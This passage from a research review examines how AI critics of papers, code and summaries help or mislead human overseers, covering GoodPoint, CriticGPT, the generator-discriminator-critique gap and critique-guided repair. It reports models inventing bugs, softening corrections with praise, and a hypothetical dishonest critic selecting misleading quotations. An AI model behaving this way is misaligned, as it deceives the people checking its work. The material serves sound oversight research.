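Gemma gave reasons more often than people did. On the full set of papers, the human average was 1.58, so at least 42% of the weaknesses on a typical paper must have been bare claims. For Gemma, the minimum is 25%. But people more often questioned the paper's central ideas, and the authors could more often tell from their questions what to change. The expert prompt greatly increased the amount of argument but made the questions less useful for revision. With that prompt, Gemma also listed fewer weaknesses, about eight per paper instead of 13, so part of the increase may come from developing each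 one further.

The argument score comes from unreliable coding. Gemma also did this coding, and people who checked 150 weaknesses agreed with it only 65% of the time on whether a weakness included a warrant or better (a kappa of 0.31). Another model, Qwen3-32B, agreed with these people 89% of the time. Most of the differences between human and Gemma reviews kept their direction when Qwen did the coding or wrote the reviews, so the direction is more trustworthy than the exact scores. Neither model checked whether the objections were true, so a critic could score 3 by inventing the claim that Section 4 reports one run and adding a warrant.

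### GoodPoint

Authors can often tell whether an objection is true, and at ICLR they answer their reviewers in public. In *GOODPOINT*, Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026) turned these answers into training data, using the discussions of about 19,000 papers submitted between 2020 and 2026. GPT-4.1 split the reviews into separate comments and labelled each reply. A comment was successful if the authors agreed with it and promised to revise the paper or address the point in future work. For example, a comment that an experiment was run only once would be successful if the authors replied "We agree and will add ten runs", but not if they replied "Appendix C already reports ten runs".

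The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in two stages. It first learned to imitate successful comments on 6,000 papers, then learned from pairs of feedback sets in which one was better than the other. In some pairs, the authors had accepted more comments from the better set. In others, GPT-5 mini had created the worse set by spoiling good comments in one of five ways. A "generic" version lost every detail of the paper, while a "vague" version still referred to the paper but lost its concrete questions and advice. The other three versions introduced a factual error, shifted to a side issue or were rude.

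Spoiling a comment by making it generic was surprisingly hard. A model that checked the spoiled comments recognised the generic ones only 62.5% of the time, compared with at least 94% for the other four kinds. It also rated the generic and vague versions as the least clearly spoiled. Mun and colleagues discarded the versions that failed, but the model trained on the rest probably learned more about accuracy and tone than about specificity.

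Before training, the model's feedback was bland and general. An AI judge rated how closely comments were tied to the paper, from 1 to 5. Qwen3-8B and another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored well below human reviewers, and even below human comments that authors had disputed. Training raised Qwen's score by 0.75 points. Thirteen researchers then rated comments on their own papers, without the help of a judge model:

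| Model | Specificity (1 to 5) | Comments accepted as valid | Comments they would act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.89 | 41.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-8B after both stages | 3.50 | 58.1% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.42 | 72.3% | 56.9% |

Specificity rose by 0.61 points in the researchers' own ratings, a statistically significant gain. The increase in valid comments was not statistically significant, with only 62 to 65 comments per model.

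Even if that increase is real, it doesn't show that the model invented fewer problems. Researchers could only agree or disagree with a comment, and one complained that a comment from the untrained model was too unspecific to "judge whether it is valid". Some of the rejected comments may therefore have been vague rather than false. A reply that the paper already contains what the comment asks for is a clearer sign of an invented gap. For human reviewers, the rate of such replies was 2.1% for comments the authors accepted and 1.3% for those they disputed. For the models, the rates were 3.1 to 8.1% and 4.6 to 24.2% respectively, so even the best model did worse than people, with or without the training.

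Authors' replies are also risky to use as a reward. An author who wants a paper accepted has good reason to agree with a harmless comment and dispute a fatal one, and Mun and colleagues acknowledge that such incentives shape the replies. They also suspect that the model they trained to predict replies accepted some comments because they were generic. In the payoff model, this would be a positive reward for vague doubt. Their main automatic score therefore depends on a separate filter for accuracy, grounding, tone and importance. With the filter, the share of successful comments rose from 8.0% to 14.7% after training. GPT-5.2's share was 45.8%.

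### Specific objections that are false

Blandness may no longer be the main problem with stronger models. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and, if so, whether it was significant and then whether it came with enough evidence. The AI reviewers were agents that could open the supplementary files and code. They could raise at most five criticisms per paper, and backed each with quotations and an explanation of what these showed.

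One agent objected that a chemistry program solved an equation without guarding against a nearly singular matrix, which can make the solution fail. It quoted the paper, the line of code and a warning from the software's documentation, and reported that the same code crashed on a singular matrix. Anyone can repeat that test, but it doesn't show that such a matrix ever came up in the paper's own simulations.

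On a composite of the three criteria, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Part of this lead may come from selection, because the AI reviews contained about four criticisms each and the human reviews about nine. Compared with the best human reviewers, the AI reviewers made correct criticisms that were more often significant and well supported, but they also made more incorrect ones. Most of these came from not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of material spread over long papers and supplements, or exaggerating minor issues. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that users of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference also complained of nitpicking, though they valued how actionable the feedback was.

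### Why some models are bland

Model size doesn't explain all the evidence, although it fits the gap between Qwen3-8B and Gemini in Mun and colleagues' study. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) counted how often reviews referred to particular parts of a paper, such as sections, figures and equations. Qwen3.5-9B did so 4.96 times per review, GPT-5 2.47 times and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 only 0.84 times. Human reviewers averaged 2.26, but GPT-5 used nearly three times as many words as they did. These counts are a crude measure of specificity, since a vague comment like "Equation 3 may need another look" also includes a reference. Their correlation with rated specificity was only 0.39 for model reviews and 0.30 for human ones.

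Training can make up for much of the difference in model size. *VIS-Shepherd* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,500 expert critiques of charts, and it performed about as well as models ten times as large. The scores measured whether the critic found the real defects, so the improvement wasn't just in style. But the wrong training can make critics less specific. According to *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), critics that learned from another model's preferences between critiques wrote richer analyses but often gave vague suggestions.

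Prompts clearly change how a critique is written. In Yang and colleagues' study, the expert prompt made Gemma argue more, and this is some of the best evidence available because it comes from a controlled comparison on the same papers. It is less clear whether prompts improve the substance. In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, Li, Qin and Liu Sheng (2025) asked Gemini to reflect on 246 journal articles and found its comments "hardly insightful" however they worded the request. Kim and colleagues got much better criticism with a format built around quoted evidence, but they also used newer models with access to files and code, so their results don't show how much the format contributed.

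Another theory is that chatbots learn during training to be polite, and so avoid saying plainly what is wrong. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) offers some support from outside peer review. When a question contained a factual error, models openly contradicted it less often if the user was looking for information than if the user had asked them to verify the claim. They could respond with praise or indirect objections instead. This shows that models can soften a correction they are able to make, but not that training taught them to. In Du and colleagues' study, the models praised the writing of every paper and scored rejected papers slightly higher than accepted ones, 7.47 against 7.43 out of 10. The models could have been polite, or they could have been unable to tell the papers apart. Politeness is a poor explanation for the agents that Kim and colleagues tested, which tended to be too critical.

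Long inputs mostly explain false objections rather than vague ones. For example, a model that loses track of an appendix will ask for something the appendix contains. A model might also fall back on general remarks when it loses track of the details, but none of these studies varied only the length of a paper. Żurawicki and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for missing locations: converting a PDF to plain text often destroys the layout.

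### Human reviewers as the standard

Human reviewers don't always set a high standard for specificity. According to *PRISM* (2026), they are good at pointing to concrete flaws, but only about 10% of their comments include an explicit fix. CycleReviewer, a model built to write reviews, scored higher than human reviewers for specificity (1.89 against 1.72), but *PRISM* found that its comments lacked depth. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomized study at ICLR 2025 in which a model gave human reviewers feedback to make their comments more specific. For instance, a reviewer who had questioned a paper's novelty was asked to say which aspects were unclear.

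Paper reviews are also only a stand-in for the oversight of AI work. Nobody knows how many errors a typical submission contains, so these studies can measure how checkable the comments are but not what share of the errors reviewers catch. Reviewers also judge novelty and importance, which have no answer key. And a paper's authors know it well enough to answer an objection, for example by pointing out that Appendix C already reports ten runs. When a model wrote the work, the person checking the objection may have no reliable author to ask.

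## Experiments in which critiques assist human evaluators

A critique can be specific and true without helping people judge the work better. To measure whether critiques help, researchers ask one group to judge work with critiques and another to judge the same kind of work without them, then compare both groups' judgements with a standard that neither has seen.

### Finding flaws in summaries

The experiment that started this line of work used a task that people can check by reading. Saunders and colleagues gave labellers a passage, such as a short story or a news article, and a summary of one aspect of it, and had them write down every flaw they could find in the summary. The labellers worked alone half the time, and otherwise also saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt with a click. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and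 the critique was that it should mention that the setting is a video game. Anyone can confirm this by finding the word "Minecraft" in the story.

Labellers found about 50% more flaws when they had critiques than when they didn't. They found at least one flaw in 78% of model-written summaries, up from 54%, and rated these summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average, down from 5.6. The biggest increase was in minor flaws, but labellers also found more major and critical ones.

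These results don't show that the labellers judged better, because someone who adopted every plausible critique would also report more flaws and give lower ratings. The labellers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. In a stricter test, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot, and record what the flaw was. Other labellers found the recorded flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with critiques. The writers of the misleading summaries accepted 73% of the objections from labellers who worked alone and 71% from those who had critiques.

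The critiques helped people find real flaws, although labellers still missed more than half of the planted ones. Valid objections per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. The shares above imply that invalid objections also rose, from about 0.2 to about 0.4 per summary.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether it helps to show people where a flaw is. They trained the model to support its critiques with quotations, which the labellers' screens highlighted. The labellers didn't find any more flaws, but they finished a little under a minute sooner. Highlighting the longest strings of words shared by the critique and the text saved almost as much time. So on texts that take a few minutes to read, showing people where a flaw is mainly saves them time searching for it.

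Some of the model's critiques were vague, and neither the model's own helpfulness scores nor the human labellers reliably filtered these out. In a small published random sample, "The answer could be clearer in its pronoun use" appears twice, once about a story set in a world with an eighth day and once about an article on Bach's motets. The model estimated the helpfulness of each at only 0.03 out of 1, and labellers rejected both. But labellers accepted "The answer could give more detail" as helpful, although that is true of nearly any summary. The model also gave a score of 0.73 to "The answer misrepresents the text", which a labeller rejected.

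### The generator-discriminator-critique gap

A critic that writes a vague objection may still have detected a real flaw. To find out how often models detect flaws that they can't explain, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities: generating an answer (G), discriminating between good and bad answers (D), and critiquing them (C). They put all three on one scale by using each to choose between two answers to the same question:

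1. The model writes answers A and B.
2. For G, the researchers take one of them at random.
3. For D, the model estimates the probability that each answer has a flaw, and the researchers take the answer with the lower estimate.
4. For C, the model writes a critique of each answer. A person rates how severe each criticism is, counting invalid ones as least severe, and the researchers take the answer that comes off better.
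5. Human labellers judge the quality of the answers chosen in each way.

Suppose answer A gets the ending of a story wrong, while answer B has only a clumsy sentence. The model gives A an 80% chance of having a flaw and B a 40% chance, so D chooses B. But its critique of A misses the wrong ending and instead objects to a character's name that is correct, while its critique of B points out the clumsy sentence. Only the critique of B is valid, so C chooses A, even though the model's probabilities correctly ranked A as the worse answer.

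One way to score each method is by how often its choice beats a random answer from the same pair. A perfect method would score 75%, because half the time the random answer is the method's own choice, which counts as half a win. Guessing would score 50%. The gap between D and C is how much the model's estimates outperform its critiques.

On summaries, D did better than C, and the gap stayed about the same across five models of increasing ability. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but they also got better at telling good answers from bad ones. On the artificial tasks, D did better on the logical formulas, but C did better on addition and on a set of reading-comprehension questions.

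C has an advantage in this comparison because the model can raise objections it isn't sure about, and a person will check them and discard the wrong ones. Nobody checks the model's own estimates. This advantage may explain the results on addition and reading comprehension, and it makes the gap on summaries more striking. Showing people eight critiques of each answer instead of one improved their choices, but not to the level of the model's estimates.

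However, the gap may not consist entirely of errors that the model detected but failed to explain. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise the style of a careless writer and rate the answer lower for that reason. It would then often identify the worse answer without having found an error in either.

The gap means that some vague doubts have a real basis, although the reader can't tell which. In another test, the model had to pick the honest summary from a pair in which the other was deliberately misleading. It did better by directly estimating the probability that each summary had a flaw than by comparing the strength of its best critique of each, however many critiques it could choose from.

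### Later evidence on the gap

McAleese and colleagues returned to the question in 2024, using code in which contractors had planted bugs. They trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Critics could therefore detect some bugs that the classifier missed, the opposite of the result with summaries. But because the researchers selected the classifier's worst failures, the figure doesn't show how often the classifier was right and the critic wrong. They concluded that training a classifier wasn't enough to extract a model's knowledge, and left the gap between classifier and critic to later work.

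Much of the later work compares only G and D. *The Future of Facts* (2026) identifies at least three kinds of "generation-verification gap", all about whether models are better at checking answers than at producing them. None requires the model to explain what is wrong. The proof-checking tests come closer because they score the verdict and the error's location separately. GPT-5 rejected many flawed solutions while misidentifying where the first error occurred. Models can also detect an error internally without mentioning it, as Phan and colleagues showed with their critique vector.

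*Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) sets models a harder task, which is to find an input that meets the conditions of a problem but makes a faulty program fail. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite this work as showing that models often can't refute a subtly wrong program even when they can solve the problem from scratch. A failing input, the easiest kind of objection for a person to check, may therefore be harder for a model to produce than a correct answer.

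### CriticGPT and human reviewers

OpenAI trained CriticGPT on human ratings of critiques to help people review ordinary programming work. The model is long out of date, but its evaluation is still one of the most detailed comparisons between human and model reviewers. McAleese and colleagues used two sets of faulty code written by ChatGPT. In the first set, contractors had inserted the bugs. The second contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, which a human rater had already caught. The inserted bugs were generally more severe and harder to find, while ChatGPT's own mistakes were more like what a reviewer would meet at work.

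Contractors saw a description of a known bug and rated four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what wrote them. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human reviewer's in 63% of comparisons. On inserted bugs, they preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the human reviewers' shorter critiques, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs.

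The human reviewers were much better at avoiding false alarms. CriticGPT's critiques contained invented bugs and nitpicks far more often than theirs, though less often than those of ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers therefore also tested teams, in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Here is how the three kinds of reviewer compared on natural bugs:

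| Reviewer | Completeness | Invented bugs and nitpicks | Preferred to a human working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | Lowest | Fewest | – |
| CriticGPT alone | High | Most | 63% |
| Human with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT | In between | 60% |

The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so they helped mainly by filtering out bad objections. They missed some, even though they could run the code and consult reference manuals. Despite the filtering, raters liked the critiques contractors wrote with CriticGPT about as much overall as those CriticGPT wrote alone.

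### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also tested whether a critic can find errors that people overlook in practice. They had CriticGPT review many ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the answers that a first rater had called flawless.

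The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, while the 6% seems to cover flawless-rated answers in general, so the difference doesn't show that reading a critique makes people four times as likely to notice a flaw. Suppose second raters would downgrade 60 of 1,000 flawless-rated answers without help. If CriticGPT objected to 250 of the 1,000, including all 60, second raters would downgrade 24% of those 250 without reading its criticism. In that case, CriticGPT would have been useful for choosing which answers to check again, but its explanations would have added nothing.

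The explanations may well have helped, but nobody had recorded the true flaws in these answers, so some of the downgrades could be mistakes caused by persuasive criticism. But the reviewers weren't easily persuaded, since in about three quarters of cases they didn't think CriticGPT had found a serious problem.

### Objections that a rater can't reject

McAleese and colleagues planted bugs partly because contractors may struggle to check a critique that makes obscure claims. Two of CriticGPT's comments on short encryption programs show what makes a claim easy or hard to check.

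CriticGPT's critique of one program was that the decryption function returned raw bytes instead of the original text. A programmer can encrypt the word "hello", decrypt it again, and see that the program returns b'hello'. This check takes a minute and requires no knowledge of encryption.

CriticGPT made two comments on the other program. The first was that the code imported an encryption library under the name "Crypto" instead of the "preferred" name "Cryptodome", which risked confusion with an older, insecure library. The second was that the code threw away an authentication tag, without which the recipient can't tell whether someone has altered the message. Both comments quote a line, give a reason and describe a danger. McAleese and colleagues say only that at least one comment on this program describes an invented bug.

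The warning about the tag is correct, and anyone who knows this kind of encryption can see that from the code. The warning about the name is probably invented, because "Crypto" is the library's standard name and "Cryptodome" is the name of a separate edition. But running the program wouldn't reveal this. A rater who has never used the library would have to look up its history, and may prefer to accept the warning, since ignoring a real security risk seems worse than changing an import.

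Only someone with the right knowledge can refute an obscure objection like this one. Even the contractors hired to rate critiques often disagreed about which of two was better when they had no description of a known bug. They agreed much more when they had one, but people who use critics on new work don't.

### Evidence, reasons and verdicts

If raters can't always tell good objections from bad ones, it matters which parts of an objection they see. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with an AI fact-checker in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The fact-checker split a sentence from one of Gemini's answers into separate claims, searched the web, quoted passages relevant to each claim, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. These outputs resemble the levels of an objection to the sum, with the quoted passages as the witness.

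The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. Its verdicts were right for 60.5% of them. Separate groups of raters judged the sentences with different parts of its output on screen:

| What the raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0%, no significant change |
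| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than without help |
| Two full cases with opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

The reasoning and verdict helped the most when they were right and did the most harm when they were wrong. Only showing the evidence without them significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Presenting two opposing cases removed both the harm and the benefit, possibly because the raters ignored both cases.

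The evidence did no harm, perhaps because raters read it critically, or perhaps because it was good evidence from which the AI drew the wrong conclusion. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the verdict was right, not by whether the evidence was misleading. Their experiment doesn't show how raters would cope with a dishonest critic that chose accurate quotations that give a false impression.

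The AI's stated confidence was more useful for deciding whether the AI or human raters should judge a sentence than as information to show the raters. Across the study's 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. Accepting the AI's confident verdicts and taking a majority vote of raters on the other 280 sentences raised accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when those raters also saw the evidence. Calibrated uncertainty therefore helped even without any explanation of what might be wrong.

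These gains depended on the raters' experience. In a later round, after the pool of raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy across all the sentences rose to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and the version with reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score made them less accurate overall than they were unaided. A company that tests its assistant only on new raters could therefore choose one that hinders experienced raters.

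### Whether people look at the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to rely on an AI's verdicts about eight claims or call for more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open two source documents. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, and a control group saw only the verdict and how certain the AI was, as a percentage.

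Participants relied on 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, with no significant difference between the groups. However, fewer participants opened every document in the two groups with explanations (55% and 57%) than in the control group (83%). Participants who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations and less on the evidence.

Skipping the reading didn't measurably increase reliance on wrong verdicts in this study. But every group had access to the documents, so the study can't show how much the documents helped. People were also much more willing to open them than in earlier work that Warren and colleagues cite, in which participants followed links to sources only 22 to 28% of the time. Having the documents on the same screen probably made people more willing to open them.

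The explanations of uncertainty show that precise locations aren't always useful. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. The AI judged this false, with 31% certainty. The explanation of its verdict pointed to the original quotation behind the claim, according to which a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. The explanation of its uncertainty cited, among other things, the match between "expended to" in a document and "invested in building" in the claim. This identifies the exact words that affected the AI's certainty, but it doesn't help a reader decide whether the claim is true. Some participants who were shown explanations of uncertainty found the explanations contradictory or confusing.

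### Experiments in which help made no difference

Recchia and colleagues tested two other kinds of help and found no overall benefit from either. In their first study, 192 people answered difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban with help from GPT-3.5. The researchers chose questions so that the model's initial answer was right three times out of four. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, and then everyone could question the model freely.

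The participants got 71% of the answers right, which was worse than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. Those who had read both arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned test found no significant benefit. The participants who had read both arguments did do better on the questions that the model got wrong, which are the cases where oversight matters most. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis, though, so the result needs repeating.

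The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers researched 48 questions each, for about 20 minutes per question. They first saw GPT-4's reasoning and its answer, which was again right three times out of four. GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of questions they could research to check its answer. For a translation into Lojban, one suggestion was to look up the exact meaning of the word "klaku", which could settle whether the translation was right. Another was to check for any "nuances or idiomatic expressions" that might matter, which is much closer to a vague doubt. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert's research.

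The freelancers with suggestions got 73% of the questions right, and those without got 74%. Ten people who did the research without AI help also got 73%, and the two best of them beat all 106 freelancers in the main study. The comparison is rough because that group was so small.

The freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that confirming any of GPT-4's claims made people more confident. An answer with nine true statements and one decisive error would then gain credibility from nearly every search. A critic could counteract this by directing the reader straight to the decisive error, but a list of mostly unhelpful suggestions can't do that reliably.

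OpenAI's researchers also got null results. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of solutions to competitive programming problems, where one solution passed all the tests and the other failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and couldn't run the code. Seeing one critique of each solution from an early critic didn't significantly improve their choices. The researchers had generated many solutions to find problems hard enough for this test, but the critic had only one attempt at critiquing each, and it usually couldn't spot the bugs either. Saunders and colleagues had earlier asked labellers to choose the better of two answers. Human-written critiques made their choices significantly more accurate, while any improvement from model-written ones was too small to distinguish from noise, so critiques can evidently improve such choices, but only if they are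 good enough.

### One critique for several evaluators

Organisations often ask several people to judge the same work so that one person's mistake has less effect. This helps most when the judges make different mistakes, but a shared critique could lead them all to make the same one.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a paper based on a single AI critique. Their ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial with one paper and four people is only a hint that a shared critique makes ratings more alike, and it doesn't show which set of ratings was better, because people can agree for the wrong reasons. One participant went back to the paper and raised a concern that the critique might be biased. The AI gave its own critique an 8 and found no faults in it.

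Sharing information doesn't always lead raters to make the same mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters who had all seen the same evidence were right 75.1% of the time individually, but their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. They must have made different mistakes, or voting wouldn't have helped so much. However, they had seen search results and quotations rather than a finished argument about what was wrong.

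## Experiments in which a critique is used to repair the answer

A model can also use a critique to rewrite an answer. Researchers give a model the same answer several times, each time with a different critique, and compare the revisions. Only the critique changes, so consistent differences between the revisions must come from the critiques.

This measures how useful a critique is, and a false critique can be useful. In the addition example, a critic that wrongly objects to the third digit of 1505629 may lead the reviser to redo the whole sum and correct the error in the sixth digit. True objections can also fail to help. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), which studies models that edit the code behind drawings, describes correct feedback that was ineffective because it was imprecise, gave no direction or left out some of the problems.

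In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), a judge model rated critiques of written work on validity, specificity, importance and other qualities, without seeing the revisions that followed. Larger critics consistently got higher ratings, but the ratings weren't enough to predict how much a given reviser would improve the text.

### Fixing an error without having to find it

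In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and fixing them separately. Their data set, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, written by Google's PaLM 2 and labelled with the location of the first mistake, if any. GPT-4, the best critic they tested, gave the right location, or correctly reported no mistake, for 40% of the solutions with the simplest prompt and 53% with the best one.

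For the repair test, the researchers supplied the location themselves. They cut the solution off just before the mistake, and PaLM 2 wrote a different step and continued from there. It received no explanation of what was wrong. For comparison, they also restarted solutions from a random step. These are the shares of wrong answers that became right:

| Task | Restart at the mistake | Restart at a random step |
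|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Closing brackets in order | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Knowing the location roughly doubled the number of repairs. Random restarts sometimes worked too, partly because restarting anywhere before the mistake also removes it. But on every task, PaLM 2 fixed fewer than half of its wrong answers even when given the right location.

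Models have since become much better at finding these mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) report that OpenAI's o3 averaged 84% across the five tasks, more than twice GPT-4's score with the simplest prompt.

### Specific, generic and no feedback

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a model write an answer, criticise it and revise it, for up to four rounds. They then replaced the specific feedback with generic feedback, or had the model revise without any. For a slow program, specific feedback might be "Avoid repeated calculations in the for loop", and generic feedback "Improve the efficiency of the code". The first row below gives the percentage of programs that the model sped up, and the other two are preference scores:

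| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the opinion in a review | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific feedback did best on all three tasks, but generic feedback provided much of the benefit. On acronyms, generic feedback added 6 points and specific feedback added 8.4. These tasks have many acceptable answers, so a reminder of the goal may be enough to improve a draft. Because the drafts diverge after the first round, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of one critique on one answer.

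In mathematics, by contrast, Self-Refine raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 92.9% to 93.1%. For 94% of the solutions, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, so its main failure was missing errors. The gains rose to more than 5% when the model received outside information on whether its answer was wrong. A verdict that doesn't locate the error can evidently help a model that would otherwise leave its answer unchanged.

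Expressions of doubt may help for the same reason. Von Recum and colleagues altered steps in models' own reasoning and let the models continue. The models usually recovered, often after writing phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Paraphrasing the reasoning removed many of these phrases and lowered accuracy, although it also changed the style in other ways. A vague doubt that is useless to a human checker might prompt a capable model to find the error itself.

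### Human and model feedback on the same programs

The cleanest early comparison comes from Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*. They took 40 programs by GPT-4 that had failed their tests and collected two explanations of each failure from human programmers and two from GPT-4. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs with each explanation, and the researchers ran the tests again. The share of repairs that passed was as follows:

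| Difficulty | With GPT-4's feedback | With human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

GPT-4's feedback was worse than the human feedback even though it was more often specific. It suggested a small, explicit change to the code in 54 of its 80 explanations, compared with 42 of 80 for people. But 32 of its explanations were obviously inaccurate, compared with seven of the human ones. People expressed uncertainty in seven explanations and GPT-4 in none. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the harm from invented errors than about the harm from vague doubts.

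The human feedback may also have helped by suggesting solutions. Only two of the 80 human explanations contained code or pseudocode, so GPT-4 wasn't simply copying. But people were slightly more likely than GPT-4 to propose a different approach, such as treating a problem as one of minimum cuts rather than shortest paths. In a repair experiment, such a hint counts in the critic's favor even if the critic never explains what was wrong with the original program.

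### A weak critic's best and worst advice

In scalable oversight, the critic may be weaker than the model it criticises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Phi-4-mini, criticise answers by the larger Phi-4, which then revised them. For each question, they selected a "best" critique that had preceded a change from a wrong answer to a right one, and a "worst" critique that had preceded the opposite change, if such cases existed. Phi-4 then used the chosen critique to revise all its answers to that question.

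On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the percentage of questions with at least one right answer was:

| Critique | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
| A separate one for each answer | 77.3 | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| Best, reused | 80.3 | 87.4 | 92.4 |
| Random, reused | 72.2 | 82.8 | 87.4 |
| Worst, reused | 68.2 | 80.8 | 83.3 |

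With 16 attempts, the worst critiques did worse than no critique by only one question. The evidence of harm is stronger with four attempts, where the difference is 13 questions.

The scoring makes these numbers hard to interpret. Random guessing among four options would produce at least one right answer in 16 tries 99% of the time. A critique can therefore raise the score just by making the answers more varied, and reusing one critique for every answer might make them less varied. With a single attempt, where variety doesn't matter, separate critiques raised accuracy by only 1.5 points.

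On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, even the worst critiques led to 88.0% success with 16 attempts, compared with 77.8% without a critique. Asking for a revision seems to help on this test almost regardless of the critique's content. With one attempt, the best, random and worst conditions should be identical because only one critique is available, but they scored 73.8%, 71.3% and 68.3%. Something other than the choice of critique can therefore shift the results by several points.

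Jin and colleagues argue that a critique can help by suggesting a general direction, such as checking a boundary case. But they sorted the critiques by their results rather than by how specific they were, so the comparison doesn't test that claim. When they later chose critiques for training, they also required each one to be relevant and useful, because a vague or irrelevant critique can precede a successful revision.

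### Damaging good critiques

Another approach is to start with good critiques and make them worse in a controlled way. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, experts had corrected model-written descriptions of videos. One correction was "the man is wearing black, not white". Gemini 2.5 Pro damaged such critiques in three ways:

- Inaccurate: it changed the correction to "the man is wearing blue, not white", or added a false objection to a description that was already correct.
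- Incomplete: it deleted a necessary correction.
- No fix: it shortened the correction to "the man is not wearing white".

The researchers then trained a video model, Qwen3-VL, on each version. The experiment therefore measures what a model learns from many critiques, and not how it revises one fixed answer. They tested the trained models at describing videos, picking the better of two descriptions and writing critiques:

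| Critiques used in training | Description score | Better description picked | Critique score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| No fix | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |

The description and critique scores measure how closely the wording matches reference texts. All three kinds of damage lowered every score. Inaccuracy did the most harm, leaving the model slightly worse than chance at picking the better description. Removing the fix did the least harm, perhaps because "not wearing white" still identifies an error that anyone can check. This ranking is tentative because deleting one correction may remove more information from a critique than changing one colour does.

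The experiment didn't test a damaged version that was only a vague doubt, such as "the clothing may need another look". Such a version would leave out both the error and the fix, so it would probably do more harm than leaving out the fix alone.

### Could the reviser have managed alone?

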